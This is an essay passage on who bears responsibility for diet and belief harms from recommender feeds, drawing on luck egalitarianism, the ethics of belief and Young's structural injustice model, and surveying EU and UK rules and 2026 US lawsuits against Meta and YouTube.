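Discussions of personal responsibility for health are mostly about costs. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from people's own choices. Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck, such as being hit by a falling meteorite, from option luck, the outcome of a gamble the person could have declined. On a simple version of the theory, society owes full treatment to a person who inherited high cholesterol but less to one who knew the risks and ate burgers every night.

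Elizabeth Anderson, who gave luck egalitarianism its name in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), objects that it would abandon people who make mistakes. An uninsured driver who carelessly causes a crash could be left to die at the roadside. Shlomi Segall answers in *Health, Luck, and Justice* (2010) that luck egalitarianism is only one part of morality, and that a separate duty to meet basic needs requires treating the driver. This answers Anderson's example, but it leaves the theory with little role in deciding who gets treatment.

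There is also a practical difficulty, because heart disease has many causes and no doctor can tell how much of Ruth's came from burgers and how much from her genes or years of poor sleep. A health service that tried to find out would have to inspect her order history.

The economist John Roemer suggested a way round some of these problems in 1993. In his proposal, a planner sorts people into types by circumstances they don't control, such as age, parents' income and neighbourhood, and measures each person's responsibility by her position within her type. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the median adult in Ruth's type orders fast food four times a month, and the median adult in her cousin's type, surrounded by fried chicken shops, orders it nine times. If Ruth orders four times and her cousin nine, both are at their type's median and equally responsible, and the cousin's five extra orders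 count as the effect of circumstances. If Ruth orders nine times, more of her consumption counts as her own doing.

This fits the finding that Beijing's younger and poorer customers were more sensitive to the restaurants around them. The weak point is deciding what defines a type. If Ruth's type includes her feed, her working hours and her father's cooking, she may be its only member, which would leave her responsible for nothing. If these are left out, she may bear the consequences of influences she never chose. People who disagree about how much choice anyone has will have the same disagreement about what defines a type.

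Those who stress income, price and surroundings can avoid this dispute by asking what opportunities people have. The Food Foundation, a British charity, estimated in 2025 that the poorest fifth of UK households would need to spend 45% of their disposable income on food to afford the diet the government recommends. On Scanlon's view, that is a strong reason not to leave these households to bear the consequences of a poor diet, because they had no good opportunity to avoid it. They can still choose, since families with the same money and shops eat differently.

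Ruth can afford the soup, so this defence doesn't apply to her. The better reasons for treating her are that her illness is out of proportion to her fault, and that nobody could fairly calculate her share of the responsibility.

### Is a false belief anybody's fault?

Ruth has also come to believe, from her video feed, that seed oils are poisonous. The mathematician W. K. Clifford would have blamed her. *The Ethics of Belief* (1877) opens with a shipowner who doubts that his old emigrant ship is seaworthy. He talks himself out of his doubts, lets the ship sail, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford argues that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to be confident on the evidence he had. He concludes that it is always wrong, for everyone, to believe something on insufficient evidence, and he makes no exception for people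 who are too busy to look into a question.

Clifford allows people to rely on others who have had the chance to know the truth and have no reason to lie. He extends the duty to everybody because beliefs are shared. A careless belief spreads in conversation and weakens other people's habit of testing what they hear, even when the believer is a labourer talking in the village alehouse.

Neil Levy argues in *Bad Beliefs* (2022) that people who hold bad beliefs have usually reasoned in much the same way as people who hold correct ones, so it is a mistake to blame their reasoning. Levy defines a bad belief as one that conflicts with the view of the relevant experts although the evidence for that view is widely available. Hardly anyone who accepts climate science has checked the models. Most defer to sources that seem competent, well-meaning and widely trusted, and so do people who reject climate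 science. The two groups differ mainly in which sources they have encountered and have reason to trust.

Those cues can be false. An industry may fund an institute with a scientific name, a journal may print anything for a fee, and a salesman may wear a white coat. Levy calls this epistemic pollution. If Ruth follows Clifford's advice and researches seed oils herself, she may find a page with forty references that she isn't trained to assess, and end up more confident in her mistake. Levy concludes that cleaning up the environment is better than telling individuals to think harder. The women of Yasawa and Komodo learned their food taboos by the same method, and it went wrong for the women of Komodo.

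Quassim Cassam, in *Vices of the Mind* (2019), puts more weight on character, arguing that traits such as closed-mindedness and gullibility get in the way of knowledge. Two sisters with similar feeds can end up with different beliefs about seed oils, perhaps because one was more careful. Levy can reply that this sister probably had a better cue, such as a friend who is a dietitian. The disagreement is hard to settle because few studies measure both people's habits of thought and the sources they have reason to trust.

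Clifford's duty seems most convincing where a believer has power over others. The shipowner could have had the ship inspected, and hundreds of people depended on him to do it. An influencer who sells beef dripping to two million followers, or a platform that has tested what its feed does to its users, resembles him more than Ruth does. Ruth still has some duty. If her doctor has told her the claim is false and she keeps repeating it to her cousin because the video was more fun, Levy's account does little to excuse her.

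Levy's argument also doesn't show that recommenders are the main source of the pollution. The feed experiments found small average effects on belief, and the bogus institutes would exist without any feed.

### Sharing responsibility without dividing it

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young developed a model for harms that have many contributors. Her book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011) begins with Sandy, a single mother of two who has to leave her rented flat because a developer has bought the building. Flats near her job cost too much, so she buys a car to live further out, and then she can't afford the deposit on the flat she finds. She faces homelessness, although every landlord and agent she dealt with acted within the law and most were decent to her.

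Young calls this structural injustice. It arises when many people follow accepted rules and pursue their own interests, and the combined result leaves some people highly vulnerable. A liability model assigns responsibility to a culprit and thereby clears everyone else. This works well for a burglary, but in Sandy's case nobody qualifies as the culprit. Young's social connection model assigns responsibility to everyone whose actions contribute to the process. Their responsibility is mainly to change the process rather than to compensate for past harm. They share this responsibility and can meet it only by acting together. Young includes the victims, who often know best what needs to change, among those responsible.

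Each party's obligations then depend on its power over the process, how much it gains from it, its interest in change, and its ability to act with others. The table applies these considerations to Ruth's dinner and her feed.

| Party | Power and gain | What it plausibly owes |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms | Control ranking and defaults, and earn money from orders and attention | To measure effects on diet and belief as well as on sales, publish them, and let users set goals |
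| Restaurants | Control dishes, portions and default sides, and gain sales | To offer lighter defaults and take part in trials like the one at Maki & Ramen |
| Regulators | Can bind all competitors at once | To set common rules and give researchers access to data |
| Users | Little power alone, and they gain convenience | To use the controls that exist, take care over what they pass on, and support joint complaints |

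A delivery company that sorts restaurants by calories may lose money to a rival that doesn't. A rule for the whole market removes that disadvantage, so a company that takes its responsibility seriously has a reason to ask for regulation, and one that lobbies against it is harder to excuse.

Responsibility for such choices doesn't have to be divided into fixed shares. Suppose Ruth orders the burger only when she is tired and it is at the top of the list, and would otherwise order soup. Each condition then makes the whole difference, so if responsibility were measured by difference made, the two shares would add up to 200%. A fifty-fifty split would only be a convention. Duties don't need such a split, because a restaurant that could easily make its default meal lighter has the same reason to do so whether or not the platform changes its ranking. Sharing a bill does require one, because the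 payments have to add up to the total.

Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that Young is too reluctant to blame people. Nussbaum argues that someone who fails in a duty to act is at fault once enough time has passed. This seems right, and it matters most for parties that know about the harm. A company may be innocent when its feed first begins to harm some users, but it is less innocent if it leaves the feed alone after its own researchers have reported the harm.

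### What European and British law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main criteria their recommenders use. Under Article 38, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that is not based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour. This second duty has applied since August 2023 to the first large platforms, none of which was a food delivery app.

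A feed without profiling may rank videos by popularity instead of date. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so Ruth might still get cheese fries. The user also has to find the option and keep it on. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to make the choice easier for Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram and to stop returning them to the profiled feed.

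Mbioh objects that the EU and UK rules treat agency as something an individual possesses, and the platform as a separate tool that reflects the user's intentions. Mbioh thinks the two now shape each other so closely that the law should govern the relationship between them, above all for vulnerable users. Offering users a switch does fit the rules' view of agency, since it assumes they already know what they want from their feeds. But Mbioh's proposal would be hard to enforce without some way of telling a good relationship from a bad one, and users' own considered wishes are an obvious candidate. The Act does contain some duties that don't depend on users at all, such as the largest platforms' duty to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their design.

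British law takes more of the burden off the individual. Since July 2025, under the Online Safety Act, services that children are likely to use have had to keep content that encourages eating disorders out of children's feeds. Since 5 January 2026, UK rules have also banned paid online advertising of less healthy food and drink at any hour, and television advertising of it before 9 p.m. The rules cover products that fall into listed categories, such as soft drinks, confectionery and pizza, and fail a nutritional test. Businesses with fewer than 250 employees are exempt, and larger companies may still advertise their brands if the advertisement doesn't identify a less healthy product.

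These limits apply to paid advertisements. They don't affect how an app ranks restaurants by predicted demand, or the clip an unpaid fan uploaded of a cook pouring cheese over fries. Since October 2022, however, England has barred larger retailers from promoting many less healthy products at shop entrances and checkouts, or on their websites' home and payment pages. Restaurants and takeaways are exempt, so these rules don't apply to Ruth's delivery app as they do to a supermarket's website.

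### American courts and addictive design

American courts have dealt with all three senses of responsibility in 2026, though in cases about children's mental health rather than diet or political belief. On 25 March, a Los Angeles jury became the first to decide an individual's claim. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman named in court as Kaley, had started using YouTube at six. The jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their apps negligently and had failed to warn of the dangers (Schulze and Leib, 2026, *Jury decides YouTube, Meta should pay $6 million in damages*). It awarded $3 million to compensate her and $3 million to punish the companies, and held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%. Ten of the twelve jurors sided with her on every question. Snapchat and TikTok had settled before the verdict without admitting wrongdoing.

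Negligence is also Graff's comparison for the risk that feeds pose to autonomy. The 70/30 split divides the damages between two defendants. It doesn't measure how much each app contributed to Kaley's depression, and it leaves out the other possible causes, such as her family and school, that Meta had in mind when it told reporters that teenage mental health "cannot be linked to a single app".

The companies' main legal defence was Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected this defence on 9 June when she refused them a new trial (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). She reasoned that the harm came from the design of the apps, whatever content they carried (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*,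 2026). Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects, which would make Section 230 meaningless, and that the science of social media addiction doesn't support the verdicts. The legal objection is stronger against ranking than against autoplay or endless scrolling, which work the same way whatever the videos contain. The scientific objection also has some force, because although experiments show that many people use apps for longer than they want to, the evidence that feeds cause lasting illness is much weaker. But a jury has to decide about one person on the evidence presented to it, and feeds with a small average effect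 can still have a large effect on that person.

Courts have also considered whether a feed expresses the platform's choices or the user's. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform exercises free speech when it selects and arranges posts according to its own standards, but did not decide whether this holds for feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok over the death of her ten-year-old daughter, who had tried a "blackout challenge" after the app recommended a video of it. The judges reasoned that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 didn't protect the company. A company that claims its ranking as speech therefore has a harder time arguing that the feed merely reflects the user. Meta is still making the free speech argument against California's limits on personalised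 feeds for minors, which it challenged in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025).

New Mexico's case against Meta went beyond damages. In the first phase, a jury considered whether Meta had misled the public. The court asked it to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. The jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The judge ruled on the second phase on 6 August in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

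The court accepted that genes, family, neighbourhood and poverty all affect young people's mental health. It also heard that the share of New Mexico pupils in grades 6 to 8 who went without eating to control their weight rose by 80% between 2011 and 2023. It found that Meta had designed features to maximise engagement, citing among other evidence a 2020 internal presentation that showed fewer notifications leading to fewer sessions and then to less time spent. According to another internal document, from 2022, an estimated 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed signs of problematic use.

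The judge, Bryan Biedscheid, concluded that the platforms were a "significant contributing cause" of a mental health crisis and therefore a public nuisance (Tech Policy Press). He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund to reduce the harm. Nuisance law has long dealt with smoke and foul water, and Biedscheid compared the platforms to factories (Engadget, *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million*). The comparison is close to Levy's idea of pollution. The remedy is close to Young's, because a contributor that didn't cause the whole problem has to help reduce it. The order also limits users under 18 to 90 hours a month and requires warnings. It applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for these measures, and Meta says it will appeal (PBS News).

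The largest case, brought against Meta by a group of states, went to federal trial in Oakland on 18 August and ended in a settlement eight days later, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states up to $17 billion over ten years (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Under its terms, users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to six in the morning, and only a parent can lift either. They can also choose a feed that isn't personalised, and an independent auditor will check that Meta complies (California Attorney General, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*).

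If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night block lengthens. About 30% of the money depends on YouTube and TikTok adopting similar measures and together paying a matching sum. These terms put Young's point about acting together into a contract, but they also let Meta pay less if its rivals refuse.

Meta settled a Kentucky school district's claims in May, after Snap, TikTok and YouTube had done so (Xu, 2026, *Meta settles school district claims ahead of US social media trial*). A second Los Angeles trial was due to begin in the autumn, which Reuters called only the second involving individual plaintiffs (*Meta, Snap Face Major US Legal Test of Youth Social Media Addiction*, 2026). Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled on 2 November (Law360, *Snap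 Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). Kaley's is therefore still the only jury verdict for an individual, and the appeal courts have yet to decide whether its reasoning stands.

The settlement with the states does more about time limits than about ranking. According to EPIC, an American privacy group, teenagers may switch to a chronological feed and turn off autoplay, and parents can make either setting the default. A man interviewed by Stocktonia, a local news site, urged Meta to make the non-personalised feed the default for all teenagers. That would probably affect more of them than the option will, since few people change a default. The Center for Digital Democracy welcomes the time limits but wants outsiders to examine the underlying systems as well as check that Meta has switched on the new features. The new protections cover users under 18, so an adult like Ruth gains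 no new control over her feed.
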